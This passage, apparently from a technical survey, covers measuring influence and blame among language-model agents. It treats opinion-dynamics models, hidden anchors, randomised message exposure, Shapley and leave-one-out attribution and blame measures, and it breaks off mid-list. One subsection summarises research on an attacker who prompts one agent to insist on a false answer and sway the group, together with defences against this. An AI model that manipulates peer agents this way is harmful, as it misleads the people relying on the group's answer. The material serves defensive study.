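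A has a large weight because it is stubborn, not because it is more persuasive. B gives A and C the same weight, 0.4 each, and C likewise treats A and B equally. But A's belief hardly moves, so B and C move towards it round after round, and each also passes A's view on to the other. If all three were equally stubborn, their weights would be equal and the mean would stay at 0.53, so the whole rise comes from the difference in stubbornness.

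The difference in stubbornness between agents matters more than its level. If B and C had no stubbornness, even slight stubbornness in A would eventually give A a weight of 1, just more slowly than strong stubbornness would.

High retention can produce the same weights. If all stubbornness is zero and A keeps about 80.4% of its own belief from round to round while B and C keep none of theirs, the weights are again 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14, and the mean again ends at 0.745. But all three agents now finish at 0.745, whereas stubbornness leaves A at 0.86 and the others near 0.69. An investigator who recorded only the group mean could not tell the two cases apart.

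### When the stubborn agent is an attacker

Abedini and colleagues study this as a security problem. Their attacker controls one agent and prompts it to insist authoritatively on a false answer, but cannot rewrite another agent's instructions or change which agents are connected. They prove that one agent can dominate the final belief if it is stubborn and influential enough, and they report that the model closely matched real discussions among several families of language models.

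The analysis identifies three defences: adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, and reducing trust in the suspected attacker. In the three-agent example, these defences reduce A's weight as follows.

| Change to the example | A's weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| B and C each give A a quarter of their peer weight instead of half | 0.59 |
| B and C have a stubbornness of 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.48 |
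| Seven more agents like B and C join | 0.32 |

Even among ten agents, A has more than three times an equal share. Extra agents are also expensive, and stubborn agents have trouble reaching agreement when they should. For these reasons, Abedini and colleagues favour lowering trust in an agent during the discussion as its behaviour becomes suspicious.

### Fitting the model to a recorded discussion

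In practice, the investigator measures the beliefs and must estimate the parameters from them. Fitting means choosing the stubbornness, retention and peer weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to the measured beliefs, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors.

With three agents and a yes-or-no claim, each agent has three unknowns: its stubbornness, its retention, and how it splits its peer weight between the other two. Each round supplies one equation per agent, so the investigator needs at least three rounds, and more to average out random variation. The investigator cannot separate stubbornness from retention using the first round alone, because the previous belief and the starting belief are still the same. Questions with more answer options help because they supply more equations per round.

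Late rounds often add little information about influence, because when the peers hold nearly equal beliefs, every way of dividing weight among them predicts nearly the same next belief. Brockers and colleagues found that opinions usually converged within the first round or two, which leaves few informative rounds for fitting the weights.

### How influence varies between questions

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to five-round discussions among five agents that could all read one another. The agents in each group were copies of one language model, either GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-72B. In some runs they all had the same instructions, and in others they had different areas of expertise, communication styles or roles, such as "doctor" or "careless student". The questions came from three multiple-choice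 datasets: 300 from MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), 300 from BBQ (a test of social bias) and 100 from CommonsenseQA. The researchers repeated everything with three random seeds.

The formula fit the discussions closely, with a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical miss of about 0.04 in a probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed distributions are identical, averaged 0.047 and ranged from 0.021 for Qwen2.5-72B on BBQ to 0.083 for GPT-5.4 Mini on MMLU-Pro. These figures measure how well the formula reproduces discussions it was fitted to, which is easier than predicting new ones.

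The fitted parameters varied widely from question to question, so Bause and colleagues compare the discussion to a mixture of experts, in which the weight of each component model depends on the input. If the parameters were constant, the discussion would amount to a fixed weighted average of the starting beliefs. Because an agent's weight on one question may not hold for the next, an investigator should estimate it for the question under investigation.

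Some of the variation must be noise, since each question requires estimating 25 parameters from a few rounds. A better test is whether real discussions are more accurate than a single set of weights chosen to work well across all questions. In the accuracies Bause and colleagues report, the discussions were more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style on MMLU-Pro, but in only 5 of 12 on BBQ and 1 of 12 on CommonsenseQA. Many of the gaps are small compared with their error margins. The weights may well shift with the question on all three datasets, but this clearly improved the answers only on MMLU-Pro.

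### Relative confidence

To examine what decides how much weight each agent gets on a given question, Bause and colleagues define an agent's confidence as 1 minus the entropy of its starting belief, scaled so that an even spread over the options scores 0 and certainty scores 1. Relative confidence is an agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent. In the example, A's confidence is 0.53, B's is 0.03 and C's is 0.12, so A has a relative confidence of about 4.5.

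Relative confidence was the main predictor of influence, ahead of absolute confidence. Competence (the probability an agent gave to the correct answer), agreement with the group's initial view, and the assigned role also mattered. A statistical model using these variables explained about 70% of the variation in influence. Another model identified whether an agent was the most influential one with 90% accuracy, though always answering "no" would be 80% accurate.

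Confident agents were more often right in the tests that Bause and colleagues examined, so following them can help. But an agent that is confidently wrong gains influence in the same way. A, which starts with a belief of 0.9 in a false claim, would probably lead the group even without a good argument.

Bause and colleagues also found that the most stubborn agents were the most influential. I'd expect that to some extent from the definition alone, because M contains Γ as a factor. The definition also makes the weights hard to estimate when groups reach consensus, as these groups usually did. Consensus in this model requires stubbornness close to zero, where the weights depend on the ratios between very small numbers. With equal peer weights, stubbornness values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give the first agent about half of the total weight, but estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 would give that half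 to the second agent. The researchers left out the 4% of fits in which the matrix calculation was most unstable.

### Generalists, specialists and opinion leaders

Agents built on different models might differ more consistently in influence. Savcisens and colleagues tested this with CoevolveSim, a simulation framework that places 48 agents in a network and asks them whether statements such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma" are correct. In each of ten rounds, an agent sees how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their social roles, but not their arguments.

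In a July 2026 abstract, Savcisens and colleagues described 1,280 simulations and reported that adding specialist models more than doubled the shift in consensus. The fuller version has 2,560 simulations, covering 20 medical statements, 32 networks and four kinds of population. Two consist of copies of one general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, with identical roles in one and random roles in the other. The other two mix Llama-3.1-8B with 14 related models further trained for fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. Roles match the models' training in one of these mixed populations but not in the other.

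Giving identical models different roles made them change their beliefs more, but they often changed back. The share of agents holding the most common view rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 points in runs with specialists and random roles. This is partly because the specialists started further apart. On average, 70% of them held the most common view at the start, while 65% of the runs with random roles and a single model began in complete agreement.

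Savcisens and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how far its neighbours moved in its direction in the round after it changed its belief. They subtracted the same figure for randomly chosen agents to remove movement that the whole population shared. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 5.75% of the variation in influence when specialists had random roles and 2.95% when the roles matched. Both shares were lower still with copies of a single model. Some agents therefore behaved like opinion leaders, but most of the variation came from other sources. This fits Bause and colleagues' finding that influence depends on the question.

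An influence model can track the group's belief well and still give no information about which agent influenced which. Savcisens and colleagues also tried several simple models for predicting each agent's next answer. The one that best reproduced the group's path to consensus used the agent's current answer and the overall split in the population, with no information about who was connected to whom. Using the answers of the agent's actual neighbours instead made the match 1 to 3 percentage points worse.

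### Pulls towards a belief that no agent stated

In both classical models, every new belief is an average of earlier ones, so no agent can become more confident in an answer than the most confident agent was at the start. Real agents sometimes exceed this limit. In one of Pokharel and Dantu's runs, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B diagnosed a case of COVID from its symptoms, and the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

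Their Hidden Anchors model explains this by giving each agent an internal belief, or anchor, that it may never have expressed. With one neighbour per agent, the update is:

change in belief = c × (neighbour's belief − own belief) + β × (anchor − own belief)

The constants c and β are the strengths of the two pulls. If the anchor equals the starting belief, the model is a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and if β is zero, it is DeGroot's. Pokharel and Dantu estimate β and the product of β and the anchor by least squares, then divide the product by β to recover the anchor, which is unreliable when β is small.

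They tested the model on ten diagnoses, with three agents in a ring, five rounds and three seeds. To check that the anchors didn't just fit noise, they estimated them on two seeds and predicted the changes in belief on the third. The table gives R², where 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Model | Runs in which a belief overshot the starting range by more than 0.10 | Friedkin-Johnsen R² | Hidden Anchors R² |
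|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The evidence for hidden anchors is thus clear for one of three models, on one small task. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge this and note that they inferred the anchors from the agents' outputs without looking for them in the models' activations.

Pokharel and Dantu report far worse results for the Friedkin-Johnsen model than Bause and colleagues do. The two studies used different tasks and networks, and they also measured different things. Bause and colleagues measured errors in the predicted beliefs, which are small whenever beliefs change little from one round to the next. Pokharel and Dantu measured how well the model predicted the changes in belief, on runs that were not used to fit it. Their test is more informative for attribution, because the investigator is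 trying to explain those changes.

If an agent has a hidden anchor that the fitted model leaves out, the model will usually attribute the anchor's effect to the agent's peers. Suppose B's belief would have risen to 0.7 just from thinking again. A Friedkin-Johnsen fit would tend to credit that rise to A, since A is the only agent whose belief lay in that direction.

### Similarity that looks like influence

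Agents built on the same model, or on models with overlapping training data, are likely to have similar anchors, so they can move together without influencing one another.

Suppose A, B and C read no messages and all run the same model, which leans towards 0.75 on this claim. Each time an agent reconsiders, it moves halfway from its current belief to 0.75.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
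|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 0.769 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.694 |
| Mean | 0.533 | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.723 |

A DeGroot model with equal peer weights fits these numbers perfectly if A keeps 86% of its own belief in each round, B keeps 12.5% and C keeps 36%. In the first round, for instance, B's peers average 0.6, and 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.575. The fit is also exact in every later round, so a longer discussion would not reveal the mistake. The fitted model gives A a weight of 0.73 in the final belief, almost the same as in the earlier example, even though A influenced nobody.

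Manski (1993) examined this problem in social science in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguishing three reasons why members of a group behave alike: they may respond to one another's behaviour, respond to one another's fixed characteristics, or simply have similar characteristics and circumstances. For agents, the corresponding causes would be peers' stated beliefs, peers' roles, and a shared model or document. Manski showed that under common assumptions, data on behaviour alone cannot separate these causes. He called this the reflection problem, because someone watching a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell from the movement which one is causing it.

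Even if A's message comes before B's change, the timing does not establish that A influenced B, as Shalizi and Thomas (2011) explain in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Friends tend to resemble each other in ways that nobody has recorded. If such a trait also affects what people do over time, one friend's past behaviour helps predict the other's future behaviour, even when neither affects the other. Statistical adjustment works only if the recorded characteristics capture the shared trait.

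An investigator of AI agents has better records than a sociologist and usually knows which model each agent runs. But this is not enough, because if all the agents run the same model, there is no variation to adjust for. The investigator also cannot tell from a model's name whether it tends to accept or reject a particular claim.

Brockers and colleagues ran dialogues between two agents on 12 topics with six language models, and separated the effect of the partner's opinion from the agents' shared lean towards the model's default stance. In most of the models, the shared lean had the larger effect. They could separate the two because they assigned each agent one of five starting opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and so could pair the same agent with partners who held different views. If the agent's belief moved the same way whatever the partner believed, the partner's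 opinion was not the cause.

The comparison with random agents in CoevolveSim also offers some protection, since it subtracts movement common to the whole population, such as drift towards a bias that all the agents share. This works because the researchers mostly placed models in the network at random, so neighbours were no more alike than unconnected agents. If an engineer had connected similar agents to one another, the subtraction would not remove their extra similarity, which would then count as influence.

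### Randomised exposure

The more general solution is to randomize which messages an agent receives. Before B updates its belief, the system would randomly give B either A's actual message or a neutral one of similar length. Over many runs, the two groups of B agents would have the same model, documents and hidden anchors on average, and would differ only in what they read from A. The difference between their average next beliefs is then the effect of A's message.

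In the example without influence, B would reach 0.575 either way, so the estimated effect would be zero. With the earlier Friedkin-Johnsen parameters, B would reach 0.56 after reading both peers but only 0.32 if all its peer weight went to C. One round of randomised messages would therefore distinguish two explanations that fitting curves to the original beliefs cannot reliably separate.

The assignment has to be random. An orchestrator that sends A's messages to the agents most likely to find them relevant would recreate the original problem, because those agents may already lean toward A's view. Even with random assignment, if B reads A's message and then writes to C, C receives some of A's view despite not being assigned A's message. The investigator can avoid this by comparing beliefs immediately after the first exchange, or by keeping each random choice of connections for a whole run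 and comparing the groups at the end.

Randomisation estimates an average effect over many runs, which may not hold for the run that failed. An investigator who can restore the agents to their state just before A's message can continue that run both with the message and without it.

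## Removing or replacing agents and running again

An investigator can remove a whole agent instead of withholding one message. For example, they can let B and C talk without A and compare the results. This requires a system that still runs and at least one new run for each agent tested.

Removing A from the three-agent example can distinguish between the two explanations that are consistent with the fitted weights. If A's stubbornness pulled B and C upwards, the mean without A ends at 0.35 instead of 0.745. If all three agents were drifting towards 0.75 on their own, the mean after three rounds is 0.70 without A and 0.72 with it.

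### Attribution as a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a value to every group of them. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe attribution as such a game and show that the results depend on three choices.

The outcome is a score for each run, such as whether the task succeeded or how many tokens the agents used. The value of a group S, written v(S), is its average score over many tasks and over the models' random variation. To explain a single failure, an investigator would instead average over repeated runs of the task that failed.

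The intervention determines what happens to the agents outside the group. Lu and colleagues consider removing these agents, having a language model estimate the effect of removing them, replacing the model they run on, and changing their prompts.

The last is the weighting. An agent's contribution is a weighted sum of the changes in v(S) when the agent is added to each group S, and the weights set how much each group counts.

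For the three agents, the outcome is the mean final belief in the false claim, and the intervention is removing agents. The values below use the earlier Friedkin-Johnsen parameters, with a stubbornness of 0.8 for A and 0.2 each for B and C. When only two agents remain, each gives all its peer weight to the other. In a real investigation, each value would be an average over several new runs.

| Group | Mean final belief |
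|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.500 (set by convention) |
| A alone | 0.900 |
| B alone | 0.400 |
| C alone | 0.300 |
| A and B | 0.829 |
| A and C | 0.814 |
| B and C | 0.350 |
| A, B and C | 0.745 |

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out uses only the full group and the groups that lack one agent. Agent i's contribution is v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full group. This gives +0.395 for A, −0.069 for B and −0.084 for C. B and C both ended up believing the claim, but their contributions are negative because the mean would have risen further if either one had been absent.

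A raised the average belief of B and C from 0.350 to 0.688, which accounts for 0.338 of its 0.395. The remaining 0.056 or so comes from counting A's own high belief in the mean. An investigator who wants to measure only A's influence on others should therefore leave A's belief out of the outcome in both runs.

The contributions of B and C also depend on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is 1 when a majority favours the claim and 0 otherwise, A's contribution is 1, while B and C each contribute 0 because removing either of them leaves the majority in place.

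### The Shapley value

The Shapley value also accounts for smaller groups, because it averages each agent's credit over every order in which the agents could join. In the table, each agent's credit is the change in value when that agent joins.

| Order of joining | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.400 | −0.071 | −0.084 |
| A, C, B | +0.400 | −0.069 | −0.086 |
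| B, A, C | +0.429 | −0.100 | −0.084 |
| B, C, A | +0.395 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| C, A, B | +0.514 | −0.069 | −0.200 |
| C, B, A | +0.395 | +0.050 | −0.200 |
| Average | +0.422 | −0.060 | −0.117 |

With n agents, the same average is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

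The case for this formula rests on four axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to v(N) minus the value of the empty group. In the example they add up to 0.245.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that make the same difference to every group get the same contribution.
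- **Null player:** an agent that never changes a group's value gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two scores, an agent's contribution is the sum of its contributions to each. It follows that averaging contributions over 100 tasks gives the same result as computing them once from the average scores.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four properties, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in their course notes, *The Shapley Value*. Leave-one-out does not satisfy efficiency in general, although its three values happen to add up to 0.242 here.

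The axioms do not determine v, and some of the choices in defining it are arbitrary. An investigator might set the empty group's value at 0.3 instead of 0.5 because the model usually rejects claims of this kind. Each Shapley value then rises by 0.067, and B's changes from −0.060 to +0.007. B would go from holding the error back to slightly promoting it, although the discussion has not changed. The leave-one-out values stay the same because they never use the empty group.

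### When either agent would have been enough

Suppose agents A and B hold the same false document, and either one alone would lead the group to the wrong answer. A third agent, C, has no effect. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still misleads the group. Leave-one-out therefore assigns zero to both, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each, because whichever of the two joins first produces the error.

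This is a serious weakness of leave-one-out when the agents are copies of one model. In one case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, it reduces an agent's contribution from 3 to 0.

The Shapley value gives agents A and B one half each whether either alone can cause the error or both are needed. These cases need different repairs, because removing one agent fixes the error only when both are needed. An investigator can tell them apart by also computing leave-one-out, which gives each agent 1 if both are needed and 0 if either is enough.

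Chockler and Halpern offer another measure, the degree of responsibility. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before a given voter's vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

The table compares the three measures. In the elections, the intervention switches a vote from the winner to the loser, and only those who voted for the winner receive credit.

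| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone is enough | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A and B are both necessary | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| 11–0 election | 0 each | 1/11 each | 1/6 each |
| 6–5 election | 1 each | 1/6 each | 1 each |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, and in the 6–5 election they add up to six. They also depend on which changes count as possible, but not on how large each change is. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election with two voters, in which one controls a block of 1,000 votes and the other a single vote. If the large voter may split the block, the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one change, an even split, would make the single vote decisive.

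Unlike the other two measures, Chockler and Halpern's definition can reflect how the outcome came about. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, but Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is zero. Similarly, if A's forged document convinces C before an identical one arrives from B, a Shapley value based on removal gives A and B equal credit, although B's message had no effect. Applying Chockler and Halpern's definition to this case requires a log that shows whose message C read first.

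### Owen and Myerson values

Copies of an agent also affect how the Shapley value divides credit. Suppose agent A and three copies of agent B could each cause the error alone. Each of the four gets 1/4 of the credit, so the copies together get three times as much as A only because there are three of them.

The Owen value corrects this by grouping agents into blocks and averaging only over orders in which the members of each block join one after another. With the copies in one block and A in another, A gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/6. In the three-agent example, placing B and C in one block gives A +0.397, B −0.048 and C −0.105. The investigator has to choose the blocks, and agents that run the same model are obvious candidates for the same block.

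The Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate with each other. It splits a group into parts that have no links between them, adds up the parts' values, and then applies the Shapley formula to the new totals. Adding makes sense for profits but not for averages. If B and C could communicate only through A, the pair without A would split into two parts with values of 0.4 and 0.3, which are 0.1 and 0.2 below the empty group's 0.5. Adding these differences would give the pair a value of 0.2, even though neither agent's belief is below 0.3.

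For a very large population, theorists can use the Aumann–Shapley value, which treats each agent as a negligible share of the whole.

### Changing an agent instead of removing it

Removal is one of several possible comparisons for A. The table shows how much the original mean of 0.745 exceeds the mean after each of three interventions.

| Intervention on A | New mean | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|
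| Remove A | 0.350 | +0.395 |
| Replace A with an undecided agent (starting belief 0.5, stubbornness 0.2) | 0.400 | +0.345 |
| Keep A's starting belief but lower its stubbornness to 0.2 | 0.533 | +0.212 |

The third intervention is similar to prompting A to keep an open mind. It measures how much of the error came from A's refusal to change its belief, rather than from the belief it started with. None of the three numbers is the true contribution, but an engineer who plans to rewrite A's prompt should use the one obtained by changing the prompt.

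Lu and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. In PlanCraft, agents craft items in a game like Minecraft. WorkBench consists of office tasks with calendars, email and customer records, BrowseComp-Plus of research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench of competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five GPT-5.4 agents with different roles.

The researchers compared four arrangements: independent agents that did not communicate, decentralized teams that shared their findings directly, centralized teams with an orchestrator, and hybrid teams with both an orchestrator and direct communication among the workers. They estimated contributions on 100 tasks per benchmark, tested the resulting changes on 200 others, and ran every configuration three times.

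Improving the agents whose removal did the most harm often helped little. On LiveCodeBench, only an agent called the Coder could edit the solution. In the two arrangements without an orchestrator, removing the Coder reduced the success rate by 0.62 and 0.64, measured as a Shapley value, but giving it a better prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

This affects a method in *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which computes Shapley values by removing agents and rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest value. Lu and colleagues compared that rule with choosing an agent by the measured effect of a new prompt. With one agent's prompt changed, success averaged 44.2% when the agent was chosen by the removal rule and 48.0% when it was chosen by leave-one-out with a prompt change in place of removal.

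### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Rerunning a debate without one agent takes many tokens, so Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, instead add one round at the end of the original debate. In this round, they tell each remaining agent to disregard that agent's responses and answer again. For a debate of T rounds among N agents, a rerun uses tokens roughly in proportion to T × N², while the extra round uses them in proportion to N.

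Cui and colleagues tested this shortcut on maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and biographies, with teams of three to five agents that mixed GPT-3.5 with a weaker model. They removed either a strong or a weak agent, for 18 comparisons in all. In 14 of them, simulating the removal changed the group's accuracy in the same direction as actually removing the agent. Many of the changes were smaller than the reported margins of error, so this is only moderate evidence that the shortcut works.

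Telling C to ignore A is also likely to cause errors, because the instruction doesn't remove the parts of A's view that reached C through B. C may be unable to tell which of its reasons came from A, since agents often switch answers before they write any reasoning.

Lu and colleagues tested a related shortcut, in which a separate judge model predicts how the team would perform without certain agents. On PlanCraft, the judges were wrong in 30–52% of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success where the real team failed. GPT-5.4 judged no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Neither asking the judge to critique its own answer nor taking the majority of three judgements reliably helped.

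The judges were better at ranking groups than at predicting their scores. In the centralized PlanCraft teams, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.67–0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. Rankings from repeated runs of the real removals correlated with each other at only 0.76–0.86, so some of the difference between the predicted and actual rankings was probably due to chance. But on BrowseComp-Plus with independent agents, the judges' rankings were largely the reverse of the real ones, with correlations from −0.77 to −0.72.

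The judges were most accurate on LiveCodeBench with independent agents, where they could predict that a team without the Coder would fail. They may therefore help choose which removals to run first, although their predictions are too unreliable to replace real runs. Judging every possible group on PlanCraft cost about $7 per arrangement, compared with $264 for real runs.

### How well leave-one-out works in practice

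For n agents, leave-one-out needs n + 1 group values, while the Shapley value needs 2ⁿ − 1, one for each non-empty group. Five agents require 6 values instead of 31, and twenty require 21 instead of more than a million. In Lu and colleagues' tests, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than the Shapley value, with the largest reduction in model replacement on WorkBench. For removal, the reduction was only 2.2 to 3.3 times, presumably because the small groups that leave-one-out skips use few tokens. Both methods also need repeated runs to estimate each value accurately.

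The leave-one-out method, which needs less computation, usually gave results similar to the Shapley method. Its ranking of the agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the Shapley ranking when agents were removed and 0.66 when their models were replaced. Lu and colleagues then intervened on the agents one at a time in ranked order and averaged the success rate over all the steps. This average was typically 0.38, and following the leave-one-out ranking instead of the Shapley ranking lowered it by 0.004.

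Much of the agreement between leave-one-out and Shapley came from teams with one indispensable agent, which any method ranks first. When the researchers kept that agent in every group and ranked only the others, the correlation between the two methods fell by 0.113 on average.

Redundancy lowered the correlation under removal more. On WorkBench, where two of the five agents had the same role and tools and the second added nothing when the first was present, it fell to 0.50 in the independent arrangement and 0.10 in the decentralized one. Independent teams are redundant by design. The system returns the first successful attempt, so no single agent is necessary on a task that two can solve.

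The finding that leave-one-out is good enough is therefore least reliable for debates among copies of one model. Lu and colleagues' agents mostly had different roles, and often different tools, while debaters may all be able to make the same argument. If every debater's leave-one-out contribution is near zero, the investigator should remove agents in pairs before concluding that none mattered.

### Removing the orchestrator

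Removing an orchestrator may show only that the system cannot run without one. The orchestrator would then get a high contribution score even if it had passed every message on unchanged and had no effect on what the group believed.

In Xia and colleagues' trading system, three analyst agents feed three outlook agents, which feed one trader. A group can produce a decision only if it includes the trader and at least one agent from each of the other layers. Xia and colleagues give all other groups a value of zero, which cuts the number of groups to evaluate from 128 to 49.

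Now suppose that every group able to run scores 1. The trader's Shapley value is then 9/14, or about 0.64, and each of the other six agents gets about 0.06. The trader gets more than ten times as much credit as any analyst because it is the only agent in its layer, not because it does its job better.

Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In every centralized and hybrid team, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate more than removing any other agent, by 0.16 to 0.34. When they kept the orchestrator's role but replaced its model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate changed by between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but it made little difference which of the two models filled the role.

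Removal can still be the right test. Someone deciding which agents to shut down to stop a harmful operation wants to know whether the rest could carry on. The objection applies when an investigator wants to know who shaped the group's answer. The investigator can then keep the orchestrator in every group and compare only the workers, or replace the orchestrator with a simple program that forwards messages without selecting or rewriting them.

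Replacement can miss an agent's influence. If the original orchestrator and its substitute would both accept the same false claim, swapping them changes nothing, and the orchestrator's measured contribution is zero even though it spread the claim. The substitute also has to be able to do the task. When Lu and colleagues used the small model Llama-3.2-3B as the substitute on PlanCraft, it took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent was effectively the same as removing it.

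Removing an ordinary agent can also change the rules. Lu and colleagues' decentralized teams stopped once 70% of the agents agreed. With four agents, three are enough, but with three agents, all of them must agree. Part of the measured effect of removing the fourth agent may therefore come from the stricter rule.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical system

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system built on GPT-5-mini. A triage agent assigns each case to specialists, a lead physician summarises their discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and safety. The researchers replaced the model behind one agent at a time with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions.

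The ranking of the agents almost reversed between accuracy and ethics. Replacing the specialist slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement. Replacing the safety reviewer reduced accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. When the researchers replaced the specialist, the triage agent and the reasoning reviewer together, the ethics score rose by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. When they instead removed three agents, chosen by the effect of removal, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

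The samples were small, so the exact ranking might change in a larger test. A change of 0.01 on the 100 diagnostic questions is one answer, and 4 points on the 200 ethics questions is at most eight. Even so, an investigator who measured only accuracy would have had no reason to replace the specialist.

### Blame compared with the best possible action

Removing an agent is often the wrong baseline for blame, because the complaint is usually that the agent should have acted differently. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) therefore takes agents that make a series of decisions together and compares what they did with the best they could have done. The total to explain is the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. A group's value is how much the result would improve if its members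 chose their best actions while everyone else behaved as before.

In one test, four agents all made the wrong choice, and at least m of them had to choose differently for the team to succeed. The table shows total blame, calculated from the paper's definitions, as a share of the avoidable loss.

| Agents that had to change (m) | One agent at a time | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
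| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 7% |

Changing one agent at a time is leave-one-out with a different baseline. It assigns the whole loss to each of the four agents when changing any one of them would have been enough for success, and it assigns no blame when success required changing two or more, however badly the agents behaved.

The shares of blame that the Shapley value assigns always add up to the avoidable loss, but an agent can increase its own blame by improving the team's result. For example, suppose a fact-checking agent works with a careless searcher and can check quickly or thoroughly.

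| Type of check | Team's score with the actual searcher | Team's score with a perfect searcher | Checker's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Thorough | 6 | 7 | 1.5 |

Half of the checker's Shapley blame depends on how well its choice would have worked with a perfect searcher. The thorough check would then have scored 7 instead of 10, so the checker gets half of that shortfall, or 1.5 points of blame. The quick check has no such shortfall, but it loses 2 points with the actual searcher, so the checker gets half of that loss, or 1 point. The checker therefore gets more blame for the thorough check, even though that is the sensible choice with an unreliable searcher.

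Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom while also guaranteeing that an agent's blame never rises when it changes its behaviour in a way that helps the team and the other agents' behaviour stays the same.

The paper's alternative, average participation, divides each possible group's potential improvement equally among the members that contribute to it, then averages the results across groups. It meets a weaker version of the guarantee and never assigns more than the total loss. However, it leaves much of the loss unassigned when success required many agents to change together, as the table shows.

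Investigators rarely know how each agent would have behaved in every situation. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that calculating Shapley blame from a best estimate of that behaviour typically assigned an agent too much blame. They suggest reporting the lowest blame consistent with the plausible range of behaviour. This protects agents from excessive blame, but it assigns them less blame as uncertainty grows.

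## Tracing views and pieces of evidence

Removing an agent is a poor test of influence when a single claim moved the group, because other agents may have repeated the claim. Suppose agent A mentions a laboratory report that supports a false conclusion, B restates the report more plainly, and C adds an explanation that makes it convincing. All three contributed, so no single agent is obviously the main influence. It is more useful to measure the influence of the report itself by asking what the group would have believed if nobody had mentioned it.

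### From messages to claims

To trace a view, the investigator breaks every message into claims, links the claims that restate one another, and finds where each first appeared. The investigator then deletes, alters or injects a claim and runs the system again.

A language model can do the first step. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 100 short arguments that people had already labelled as for or against a proposition. The model found at least one claim in 97 and put the strongest claim on the right side in 94. It also split 20 single arguments into several claims, so the number of extracted claims is a poor measure of how much an agent argued. Real messages are also messier than these one-point arguments.

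To link restatements, Yang and colleagues convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They treat two claims on the same side as one if the similarity of their numbers exceeds a threshold, set between 0.60 and 0.85 depending on the experiment. A low threshold merges different arguments, while a high one leaves paraphrases separate, so one claim appears to have several independent origins.

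The search for the first appearance should include tool results, retrieved documents and memory as well as messages.

### Deleting a claim

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* contains a careful deletion test. It took 160 recorded runs and selected one link from each, where a model reading the log had concluded that a point in an agent's output depended on earlier points. It then reran that agent in three conditions:

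- **Original:** the agent reads the same context as before.
- **Deletion:** an editor removes every mention of the earlier points, including paraphrases and repetitions.
- **Sham edit:** the context goes through the same editing procedure but keeps all its content.

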